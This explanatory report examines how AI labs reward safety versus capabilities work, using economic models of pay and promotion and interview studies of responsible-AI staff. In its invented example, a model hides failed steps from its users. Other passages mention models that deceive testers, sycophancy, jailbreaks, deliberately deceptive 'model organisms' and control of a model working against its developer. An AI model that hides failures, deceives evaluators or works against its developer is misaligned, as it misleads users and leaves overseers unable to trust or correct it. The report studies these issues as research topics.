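# Prestige, promotion and career rewards for safety versus capabilities work at AI labs

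## What are safety and capabilities work, and how do AI labs reward either?

AI labs are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in the field commonly divide the labs' research and engineering into capabilities work, which mainly aims to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply, and safety work, which mainly aims to prevent harm from models. Many researchers have the skills for either, so the pay, rank, credit and esteem a lab gives for each could affect which one they choose.

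Typical capabilities projects make language models more efficient or improve reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward (Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety*, 2023). Safety work includes alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computation), tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also covers policy work and protecting models from theft.

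Defining safety work by its aim has support in philosophy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. Their definition is deliberately broad and includes bias, privacy and misinformation, which safety researchers often treat as marginal and technology companies usually label separately as responsible AI. They also argue that the definition has practical consequences, because a field's boundaries influence how its members judge research and whom outsiders accept as an expert.

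The two kinds of work could instead be defined by their effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) leans toward this approach when it recommends that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect. But effects are hard to foresee, and Richard Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* that important findings tend to be useful in many directions at once. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing safety research useless or harmful. Much machine learning research improves narrow products and fits neither category, so Ngo distrusts popular comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers. Classifying work by its aim is more workable, though it also has problems.

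### Three cases on the border

Training from human feedback is the case people argue about most. After its initial training, a language model predicts the next piece of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3 better at following instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored higher.

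OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, and some of the results were safety improvements. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the new model, InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, although it did no better on two tests of bias. But the contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model that people prefer at less than a hundredth of the size is a large commercial gain for a company that sells access to its models.

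InstructGPT's training made it worse at some standard language tests, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. The team reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training. Anthropic's paper on the same method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found a severe alignment tax only in smaller models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better on language tests after the training, and models already tuned on computer code became better at programming.

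Anthropic said in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was safety research. It gave three reasons: later safety methods built on RLHF, more honest models can help with alignment research, and a method that also makes models more valuable gives developers a reason to spend money on safety. This view is convenient for a company that sells such models, but the first reason holds up well. Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with a model's own feedback guided by written principles, is a direct descendant of RLHF. Anthropic put this kind of work in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", distinct from plain capabilities research and from "alignment science", which checks whether models really are aligned.

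Tests for dangerous abilities also blur the line between safety and capabilities work. To learn whether a model is dangerous, a lab has to find out what it can do, and a high score is also evidence of a good product. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team, a safety group, stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities. In 2024, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, treated the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone as one sign of a risk called model autonomy. OpenAI's staff found that an existing coding test, SWE-bench, made models look weaker than they were, because many of its tasks were vague or rejected correct answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, from which the company and the test's creators selected 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16%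 on the old test to 33.2% on the new one.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to avoid underestimating a risk, but within eighteen months it had become a standard figure in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By then OpenAI had stopped reporting it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks that the company audited had material flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, and later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Throughout, the company used the scores both to make safety decisions and to track progress. An engineer who repairs such a test for safety reasons therefore also gives the capabilities teams a better target.

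Interpretability research can serve both safety and capabilities. The safety argument for it, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini set it out, is that behaviour alone may be too weak a guide to a model that could deceive its testers. Engineers can use the same knowledge to build stronger models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that reason at length before they answer, proposes that interpretability findings should guide the design of reinforcement learning algorithms, and cites work suggesting that current training makes poor use of part of a model's depth. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more generally that developers who better understand what they are building can build it faster. Neither the proposal nor the argument establishes how much interpretability has sped up development so far.

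This case also shows a weakness in defining research by its aim. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested calling research "alignment research" when its main goal is to make AIs aligned. The commenter argued that researchers usually state their motives and can judge them far more easily than the long-run impact of their work. Ngo objected that someone could read every interpretability paper by Chris Olah, a leading researcher in that field, and still not know whether he qualified, because curiosity about neural networks may drive him as much as concern about harm. Ngo also feared that such a definition would steer grants to people who profess the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that nobody should award grants on that basis.

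Part of this dispute goes away if work is classified by the project's aim rather than the researcher's. A team assigned to detect deception does safety work even if one of its members is simply fascinated by neural networks. Managers still have a problem, because they must compare finished work, and a finding about a model's internals looks much the same whatever the project's aim was.

Individual researchers often do both safety and capabilities work. A researcher might ask contractors to compare answers to questions about dangerous pathogens, so that the model learns to refuse, and then run the same process on questions about spreadsheets, so that the model becomes more useful in an office. She could also run a coding test and send the score both to the people reviewing risks and to the people writing the launch announcement. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a researcher's blog post,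 lists more topics that belong to both fields, including "unlearning", the removal of knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Any comparison of safety staff with capabilities staff therefore compares teams and job descriptions, and some people would fit in either group.

### Four kinds of reward

In *Organisational culture*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (1990) listed the criteria leaders use to allocate rewards and status among the primary ways they teach staff what counts, and formal creeds and charters among the secondary ways. His distinction is a reason to look at what a company rewards as well as what it writes about its values.

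At an AI lab the rewards are of four kinds:

- pay and equity, meaning salary, bonus and a share in the company;
- rank and promotion, meaning a person's level in the company and the chance of moving up;
- public credit, meaning a name on a research paper, on the published list of a model's contributors, or in a system card (the document that reports a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests);
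- esteem and influence, meaning how colleagues regard the work, and whether leaders change a decision because of it.

A researcher can receive some of these rewards without the others, such as high pay and public credit with very little influence. Suppose Ruth moves to safety full time and discovers that a model hides failed steps from its users. Her lab pays her as much as a colleague who makes training cheaper, because rival labs would readily hire either of them. Her paper brings citations and invitations to speak. But she isn't promoted, and when she asks for two more weeks of testing before a launch, the head of product launches on schedule anyway.

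Her colleague's position may be nearly the opposite. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress across the field. Under a policy like that, someone who makes training much cheaper may be unknown outside the company but well known to its chief executive. He and Ruth would look equal in a survey of salaries, and she would rank higher in a count of published papers, but neither measure would show who gets listened to before a launch.

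### Levels, panels and the shared title

Outsiders rarely see an employee's rank. A large technology company places its engineers on a ladder of numbered levels, each with a pay range and a description of the expected work. Young companies tend to have looser systems. Levy and Nash observe in *Job Titles and Levels* that startups often pick titles quickly and without much thought.

In the sample engineering ladder in Holloway's *Setting Levels and Titles*, a level 4 engineer has perhaps four to seven years of experience and can solve most problems. A level 5 engineer affects the design, quality and timeline of an entire product or service. Level 6 is for a handful of people who turn company strategy into goals for a department. This wording suits people whose work results in a product. A safety researcher can also meet these criteria, but may have to explain why it was better to launch later.

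The career ladder usually splits partway up into a management track and an individual contributor track. On the individual contributor track, an engineer can keep doing technical work and still reach a rank and salary comparable to a senior manager's, often under a title such as "staff" or "principal" engineer. This track matters a great deal for researchers, because many of them would be poor managers or would hate the job.

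An engineer normally needs a written case to be promoted. She and her manager describe what she did, how difficult it was and what changed as a result, and colleagues add their assessments. A promotion panel of managers or senior peers then compares the case with the description of the next level and with other candidates' cases. Practice varies, and some companies convene panels only for senior promotions and leave junior ones to the manager. A panel protects staff from the whims of a single boss, but its members decide from a few pages and may never have worked with the candidate. Ruth's colleague can write down how much money he saved, while Ruth may have to describe an accident that did not happen, which is hard to measure.

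There is little public information about how closely AI labs follow this pattern, and job titles don't help much. The trade publication Reworked reports that researchers and engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI share the title "Member of Technical Staff" regardless of seniority. Both companies were trying to remove a divide between researchers and engineers, but the shared title also doesn't show whether someone works on safety or capabilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", as quoted in Business Insider's *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, likewise tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research.

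The title "Member of Technical Staff" also hides rank. Simplify, a job-search site, explains in *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?* that internal levels still exist, and that the vague title makes it harder for rivals to work out who does what and poach staff. Two people with the same title may therefore be several levels apart and paid differently.

People can usually tell which team an employee works on, even when the job title is as general as Member of Technical Staff. Peter Bailis left his post as chief technology officer of the software company Workday in 2026 to take that title at Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Workday's CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role* reported that he would work on reinforcement learning engineering. Author lists are also visible, and people inside the lab can see whom the leaders consult.

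A former Meta and OpenAI employee recalls in *Whither Titlelage?* that some of the best times of their career were spent working without differentiated titles, but thinks large companies can hardly do without them. Staff need a quick way to decide how much weight to give a stranger's opinion, and a title is a reasonable proxy if the company gives titles out with discipline. Where everyone has the same title, staff probably judge partly by the name of the stranger's team, so a safety researcher starts out with whatever standing the company gives safety teams.

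## Why is safety work harder to reward?

A lab's leaders could value safety and capabilities work equally and still reward capabilities work more, because its results are easier to measure. In economic models of pay and promotion, that difference in measurability alone is enough to draw effort and promotions toward capabilities work.

### One researcher with two duties

Economists call one version of this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to bonuses. The paper argues that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one takes effort away from the others.

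In a simple version of their model, a researcher puts effort t₁ into capabilities work and t₂ into safety work. Each unit of effort produces, on average, one unit of measured result. The lab rewards these results at rates b₁ for capabilities and b₂ for safety, which could mean money or a better chance of promotion. The burden of this effort on the researcher is ½(t₁² + t₂²) + g·t₁·t₂. The squared terms mean that each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The number g, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the two tasks compete for her time and attention. At 0 they don't compete, and near 1 an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other.

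She chooses the efforts that make her reward minus her cost as large as possible:

b₁·t₁ + b₂·t₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − g·t₁·t₂

At the best point, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it earns, so

b₁ = t₁ + g·t₂
and b₂ = t₂ + g·t₁.

Multiplying the first equation by g and subtracting it from the second leaves b₂ − g·b₁ = t₂(1 − g²). The same step the other way round gives t₁, so that

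t₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²)
and t₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²).

The capabilities reward b₁ enters the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. If the lab raises it, safety effort falls, even though nobody has touched the reward for safety. And if b₂ is no more than g times b₁, the researcher does no safety work. With g = 0.5 and b₁ = 1, the numbers are:

| Reward for safety, b₂ | Capabilities effort, t₁ | Safety effort, t₂ |
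|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

So a lab that rewards safety half as much as capabilities gets no safety work. It could fix this by raising the safety reward, b₂, if it had a measure of safety results it trusted. It could also lower the capabilities reward, b₁. Cutting b₁ from 1 to 0.625 while keeping b₂ at 0.5 produces 0.25 units of safety effort, but it reduces capabilities effort from 1 to 0.5, which few labs in a race would accept.

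The researcher's own convictions also affect her choices. If she values each unit of safety work at 0.3 for its own sake and the reward for it is 0.5, she behaves as if the reward were 0.8. Many people on safety teams presumably have such a motive, so the problem is smaller for them than in the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for a strong reward on one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure. In the extreme case, an employer needs two tasks done but can measure only one. Suppose the worker is willing to put in a normal week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all her hours to it, so the employer does better to pay only the salary. This holds even if the measure is excellent and the worker is happy to take financial risks. In one of their examples, a teacher offered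 a bonus for test scores might stop encouraging curiosity, which tests don't measure.

The paper also recommends putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and using strong incentives only in the first. A lab with a separate safety team has done something like this, whatever its reasons were. Ruth works on safety full time, so she has no capabilities bonus drawing her away from it. But if her lab has a single career ladder, its promotion panel still has to compare her with people whose results are much easier to measure.

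### What a promotion panel can infer

Holmstrom dealt with this kind of inference in separate work on what economists call career concerns. An employer cannot observe ability directly and has to infer it from results, which also depend on luck. A sensible promotion panel therefore doesn't take a result at face value. It starts from the average researcher and moves its estimate only part of the way toward what the result suggests. With bell-shaped distributions, the fraction it moves is

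ability variance / (ability variance + noise variance),

where variance measures how widely something is spread.

Suppose ability has a variance of 1 in both jobs. The noise has a variance of 0.5 in the capabilities job, because a cheaper training run shows up plainly in the accounts, and 4 in the safety job. The panel then gives a capabilities result a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67, and a safety result a weight of 1/5, or 0.20. If a researcher is two units better than average and has neither good nor bad luck, the panel will judge her to be 1.33 units above average if she works on capabilities and 0.40 if she works on safety. With a promotion bar of 1.0, she is promoted only if she works on capabilities.

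In the safety job, she would need a lucky result to be promoted. To be rated 1.0 above average, she needs a result of 1.5 in the capabilities job and 5 in the safety job, and her chances of getting one are about 76% and 7%. Across two equally talented groups, the panel would promote about 11% of the capabilities researchers and 1.3% of the safety researchers. This gap arises even though the panel isn't prejudiced and uses the evidence as well as it can, because one capabilities result is as informative as eight independent safety results.

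Noise also helps weak researchers, because someone two units below average appears only 0.40 below in the safety job. It also weakens the incentive to work hard, because an extra unit of output raises a person's reputation by 0.20 in the safety job, compared with 0.67 in the capabilities job. A panel could correct part of this by setting a separate standard for each job, if it knew how noisy each job was.

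Noise can also lower b₂, the safety reward in the multitask model. A bonus tied to a noisy measure makes a person's income depend partly on luck, which most people dislike, so the standard advice is to pay smaller bonuses where noise is greater. With the numbers above and a moderate dislike of risk, the best bonus for each task taken alone is 0.67 for capabilities and 0.20 for safety. But 0.20 is less than half of 0.67, so a researcher with both duties and g = 0.5 would do no safety work. A lab that sets the two rewards separately, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows is a mistake, can get this result even if everyone there thinks safety is important.

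### Credit for problems that never happen

Prevention is also hard to reward because there is nothing to see when it succeeds. Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied this problem in manufacturing and product development in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Managers had more and more good methods for improving quality, and a few companies had used them with great success, but Repenning and Sterman observed that most attempts to use them achieved little.

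Their explanation is a feedback loop. Staff divide their time between producing things today and improving the process, for example by maintaining machines or removing the causes of defects. When output falls short, managers press for more, and staff most easily find the time by cutting improvement work, because skipping it does no immediate harm. Output rises at once. Some months later the neglected machines break down and the defects come back, so output falls short again and managers press for more, leaving even less time for prevention. The loop can also run in the good direction, with fewer defects leaving more time to prevent the next ones, but the organisation has to accept lower output first.

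When managers push people harder and output goes up, they can easily conclude, wrongly, that people had been slacking. The damage arrives too late for anyone to connect it with the pressure. Everyone sees the engineer who rescues a failing project at the last minute, but the one whose project never got into trouble looks as if she had an easy job.

The evidence comes from company case studies. A car maker's electronics division introduced a development process meant to catch design problems early, but its engineers were already behind on current projects, and many skipped or postponed the extra steps. At the chemical company DuPont, maintenance crews spent so much time repairing breakdowns that they had little left for preventing them. The company spent more on maintenance than its best competitors, yet its plants ran less reliably. These cases make the loop believable but can't establish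 how common it is. A lab worried about a rare and severe accident may also have nothing it can count the way a factory counts breakdowns.

Even when a safety fix works, a year without incidents can add little to the case for promoting the person who made it, because the year might have been quiet anyway. In an invented example, a flaw in a model causes a public incident in one launch out of 20, and Ruth has a fix that, if it works, cuts the rate to one in 100. Her manager thinks there is an even chance that it works. The lab then goes a year, with four launches, without an incident. The chance of that was 96% if the fix works and 81% if it does nothing, so the manager should now be 54% confident in the fix, up from 50%.

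Not all successes in safety work are hard to see. A safety researcher who can reproduce a flaw in a test and show that it disappears after the fix has evidence for a promotion panel. Capabilities teams also have successes that are hard to see, such as a long training run that didn't crash. The difference in how easily the two kinds of work are rewarded depends largely on how much of each people can test.

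### Do safety experts agree about good work?

The promotion example used a made-up noise variance of 4. Nobody has published a measurement of how noisy safety results are inside a lab, but there is now some evidence on whether safety researchers agree about which projects are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI models can pick the research proposal that experienced safety researchers prefer. Building the test required first finding out which proposals the researchers preferred.

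The study began with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit safety group) and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first scoring it alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

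Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the opposite pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only among judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. People are likely to quote this figure, but it describes only the clearest cases.

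The rate at which two judges agree implies how much weight a promotion panel should give to one judge's score. If each score is true quality plus bell-shaped noise, two judges will agree on which of a pair is better with probability ½ + arcsin(w)/π, where w is that weight. The weights of 0.67 and 0.20 in the example correspond to agreement of about 73% and 56%. The 53% agreement in TASTE corresponds to a weight of about 0.09, so first impressions of these proposals were even noisier than the scores in the invented safety job.

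This is limited evidence about promotion panels, because the researchers judged proposals and a panel mostly judges finished work. The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that each proposal got about ten minutes of reading and discussion, and the paper's schedule supports this. When the team analysed the discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% from text that confused both, and more time would help with these. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a project important, tractable or new. A promotion panel would still face these last two kinds of disagreement even if it had more time.

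The largest gap in this evidence is that nobody ran the same exercise with capabilities proposals, whose reviewers might disagree just as much. Training good research judgment seems to be hard in any field. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, though it cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of quality. Capabilities researchers do have an advantage once the experiment is over. *TasteVal* (2026) gave AI research and development tasks to 24 experts, at least two for each task, with the same computing and time budgets. Each task had a score, so the best human attempt could serve as the expert standard without debate over which was best.

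A lab can't yet get around the disagreement by asking a model to judge. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

### Safety results with a score

Some safety results are easy to compare. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests. These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). AI agents then looked for ways to train the behaviours out of small open models.

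The team scored methods for each behaviour on three to five tests, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero however well it did on the others. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a leaderboard. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

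Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

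Everyone could see who won, which matters more for rewards than who it was. A researcher who reduces sycophancy in a setting like this can show a promotion panel a number as clear as the savings on a training run, along with evidence that it isn't a fluke. The claim that safety results are noisy is therefore wrong for well-defined failures, though it seems much closer to right when researchers are deciding which failures to worry about next.

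A reliable score also takes a lot of work to build. When agents optimised against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a lab needs several tests and a hidden one before it can trust the number. A panel may struggle to judge the work of designing these tests. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) separates problems that have a number anyone can check, such as robustness to jailbreaks and some training problems, from those where a number is harder to find, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

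The lower cost of AI agents could push human researchers further toward work that has no numerical score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150. If labs give the scored problems to agents, the remaining safety staff will spend more of their time on threat models, new tests and surprising results, and a panel will find their records harder to compare. The same may happen to capabilities staff, since labs are also automating scored capabilities tasks. The gap between the two groups could therefore shrink, even as everyone's work becomes harder to judge.

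### Safety topics with a commercial return

Safety topics differ in how easily they can be measured, and some also help to sell the product. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on large-scale misuse and accident risks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into its best-fitting topic and considered what reasons a company would have to pursue each topic.

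Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness to unusual inputs and 9 about tests for dangerous abilities. Three were about honesty, the topic closest to Ruth's discovery about hidden failures. One was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. None were about the risks of many AI systems interacting, or about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer.

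Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial motives: protecting the company's reputation, complying with regulation, and making the product more useful. Work on human feedback helps with reputation and usefulness, as the InstructGPT project illustrates. In the terms of the multitask model, a researcher on that topic can earn part of the capabilities reward while doing safety work. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' motives to grow much stronger for three topics with few or no papers: model organisms, interactions between many AI systems, and attempts to build systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs. They suggested that those topics might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

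The study counted papers, so it doesn't show whether people working on human feedback were promoted faster. It also missed the companies' unpublished work, and some kinds of safety research are risky to publish. The pattern has shifted since. Baig and colleagues started with fellowship proposals from late 2025 and early 2026, some of them written by researchers at Anthropic. The proposals were about control, model organisms and ways to supervise models that are better than people at a task. Supervision was already well covered in the 2024 count, as part of the work on human feedback, but the three companies together had published only one paper on model organisms and none on control. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. Commercial motives alone may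 therefore have been a poor guide to what safety researchers, including some at Anthropic, would propose next.

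## What do studies of technology companies show about promotion for responsible AI staff?

Most large technology companies began working on responsible AI around 2018, and researchers have published interview studies of the companies' staff since 2019. Most of these studies found that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. They contain much less evidence about promotion, and very little about AI labs.

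Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, and checked the first 300 results of each query in several broader databases. They then followed citations until they found no new papers. To qualify, a paper had to be peer reviewed, deal specifically with AI, and draw on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar contact with people working in industry. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants each. Only two papers reported a controlled experiment.

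More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. The main complaint is about resources. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to core models first, and product teams set the timetable, which may leave responsible AI staff time for only a superficial check. Even senior responsible AI staff often direct hiring toward product development.

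This count includes any paper that mentions the problem, even if the researchers didn't measure it, and it doesn't cover promotion rates. Researchers also recruit from a small pool of specialists, so the same employee may have taken part in several studies. Still, the complaint appears over six years and at many kinds of company, so it probably doesn't come from just a few unhappy teams.

Deng and colleagues cite eight studies for the finding that many people avoid responsible AI because of these problems and choose work with more resources. This evidence is second-hand, because the interviewees described their colleagues' motives. Two of the eight studies are also less directly relevant, since one is about the neglect of data work and the other is about open-source deepfake software.

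The review also describes improvement. In the earlier studies, responsible AI often depended on individual enthusiasts, who might discover a bias by accident. Studies published since 2023 describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts who do this work as their job, with established procedures for testing fairness. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. In some companies, certain employees' performance targets now include good documentation of model evaluations. This is the review's clearest sign of a change in rewards, because managers can assess employees against a target.

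But a dedicated role doesn't guarantee a good career. Deng and colleagues warn about symbolic compliance, in which a company creates roles, committees and documents that satisfy regulators but hardly affect its products. Someone in such a role may have a secure salary but still struggle to show a promotion panel that her work changed anything.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of them current or former ethics staff at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The names below are the study's pseudonyms.

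The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly. They struggled because product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders expected frequent launches. Teams often asked for advice only after a model was trained, so any serious suggestion threatened the launch date. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, said the typical answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team in delaying a launch, because senior leaders had nothing to gain from it.

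A launch is useful in a promotion case because it has a date and everyone who worked on it can mention it. An ethics specialist who gets a launch delayed may prevent some harm, but she may also weaken the promotion cases of a dozen colleagues, some of whom might later assess hers.

Company-wide targets make this worse. Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, a figure such as revenue or monthly users that every team should help to raise. In the multitask model, such a metric increases the reward for measured work across the whole company. Dave, who worked on user safety, said that quarterly goals got in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Someone had advised him to get the chief executive to make one of the North Star metrics about ethics or fairness, which he thought would have "just changed everything".

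Ethics staff tried to produce numbers of their own, but the standard of proof was very high. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

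Ali and colleagues conclude that companies were likely to judge people by their contribution to these metrics, so anyone who stopped to investigate an ethical problem risked missing a promotion. This is a reasonable inference from what interviewees said about targets and deadlines. But the researchers did not have promotion records and don't report how many ethics staff were turned down for promotion.

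Reorganisations are less directly connected to promotion. James's team had three different bosses during his three-month internship. Ali and colleagues describe the damage as lost knowledge and broken relationships. Ethics staff depended heavily on relationships because they rarely had the authority to order a change, and a promotion case depends on relationships too. Suppose Ruth spends a year persuading a product team to test for hidden failures, and a month before her case is due, a reorganisation gives both her and the product team new managers. The people who could best explain what she changed have moved on. An engineer on the product team also has a new manager, but there is still a record of the product she launched.

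The interviews also help explain why the risk fell on whoever raised a problem. Most of the companies did not require an ethics review early in development. An objection is one possible result of a required review, but without that requirement somebody has to decide to speak up, and colleagues can hold that person responsible for the delay. Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics, because he expected to be the one to find a problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He noted that people in this position are often too junior to make such decisions.

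Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said that those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination. She felt obliged to speak up when something seemed badly wrong. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported, as an example of what could happen.

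A few companies had partly addressed this problem by requiring an impact assessment at the start of each project and sending sensitive products to a committee for approval. Interviewees mostly liked this arrangement. It also means that the committee, rather than a junior employee, has to tell the team to wait.

### What performance reviews left out

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on performance reviews, though it is also among the oldest. It draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Others had gone well beyond their job descriptions to investigate possible bias in models that were about to be deployed,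 sometimes at risk to their careers. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had produced results.

People with official roles also had problems. Interviewees most commonly said that their companies measured them on work that brought in revenue, and some had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users. They also said that performance evaluations did not account for responsible AI work, and that companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Rewarding complexity is particularly bad for responsible AI work because the best advice is sometimes very simple. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a case where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature.

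The rewards were better in a minority of organisations. A small number of interviewees said their companies explicitly included responsible AI in their paid jobs. A few companies rewarded people for teaching colleagues about the subject or for taking risks for the public good. Most of those with official roles also valued the freedom to shape their own jobs, though this may hurt their chances of promotion if the panel has no standard job description to compare them with.

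*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) identifies two more obstacles, based on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. One interviewee pointed out that a company often has only one responsible AI team, so a specialist who gets on badly with her manager may have to leave the company or the field, whereas an engineer can usually transfer to a similar job elsewhere in the company. The other obstacle is low prestige. Seven of the 16 said that people saw responsible AI as grunt work, although Wang and colleagues consider many of its technical problems hard.

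Wang and colleagues also write that much of the work is voluntary and doesn't help people's careers, citing Ali and colleagues and another earlier study. It therefore isn't a new finding, and such repetition is one reason to be careful with the count of 120 papers.

### What persuaded companies to give the work priority

Wang and colleagues mainly asked what had led companies to spend more on responsible AI. Their answers matter for promotion too, because a panel is more likely to value work that the company's leaders already care about.

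All 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad press, and six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. Nobody gets credit for preventing an accident, but another company's scandal helps by showing leaders the damage an accident might do. Nearly all the interviewees also mentioned the law, and 13 mentioned customers, who seemed to matter most in banking and healthcare. Seven said that their companies could use responsible AI to stand out from competitors. Good press was a much weaker motive, and the only notable example was a public ethics award that one organisation wanted to live up to.

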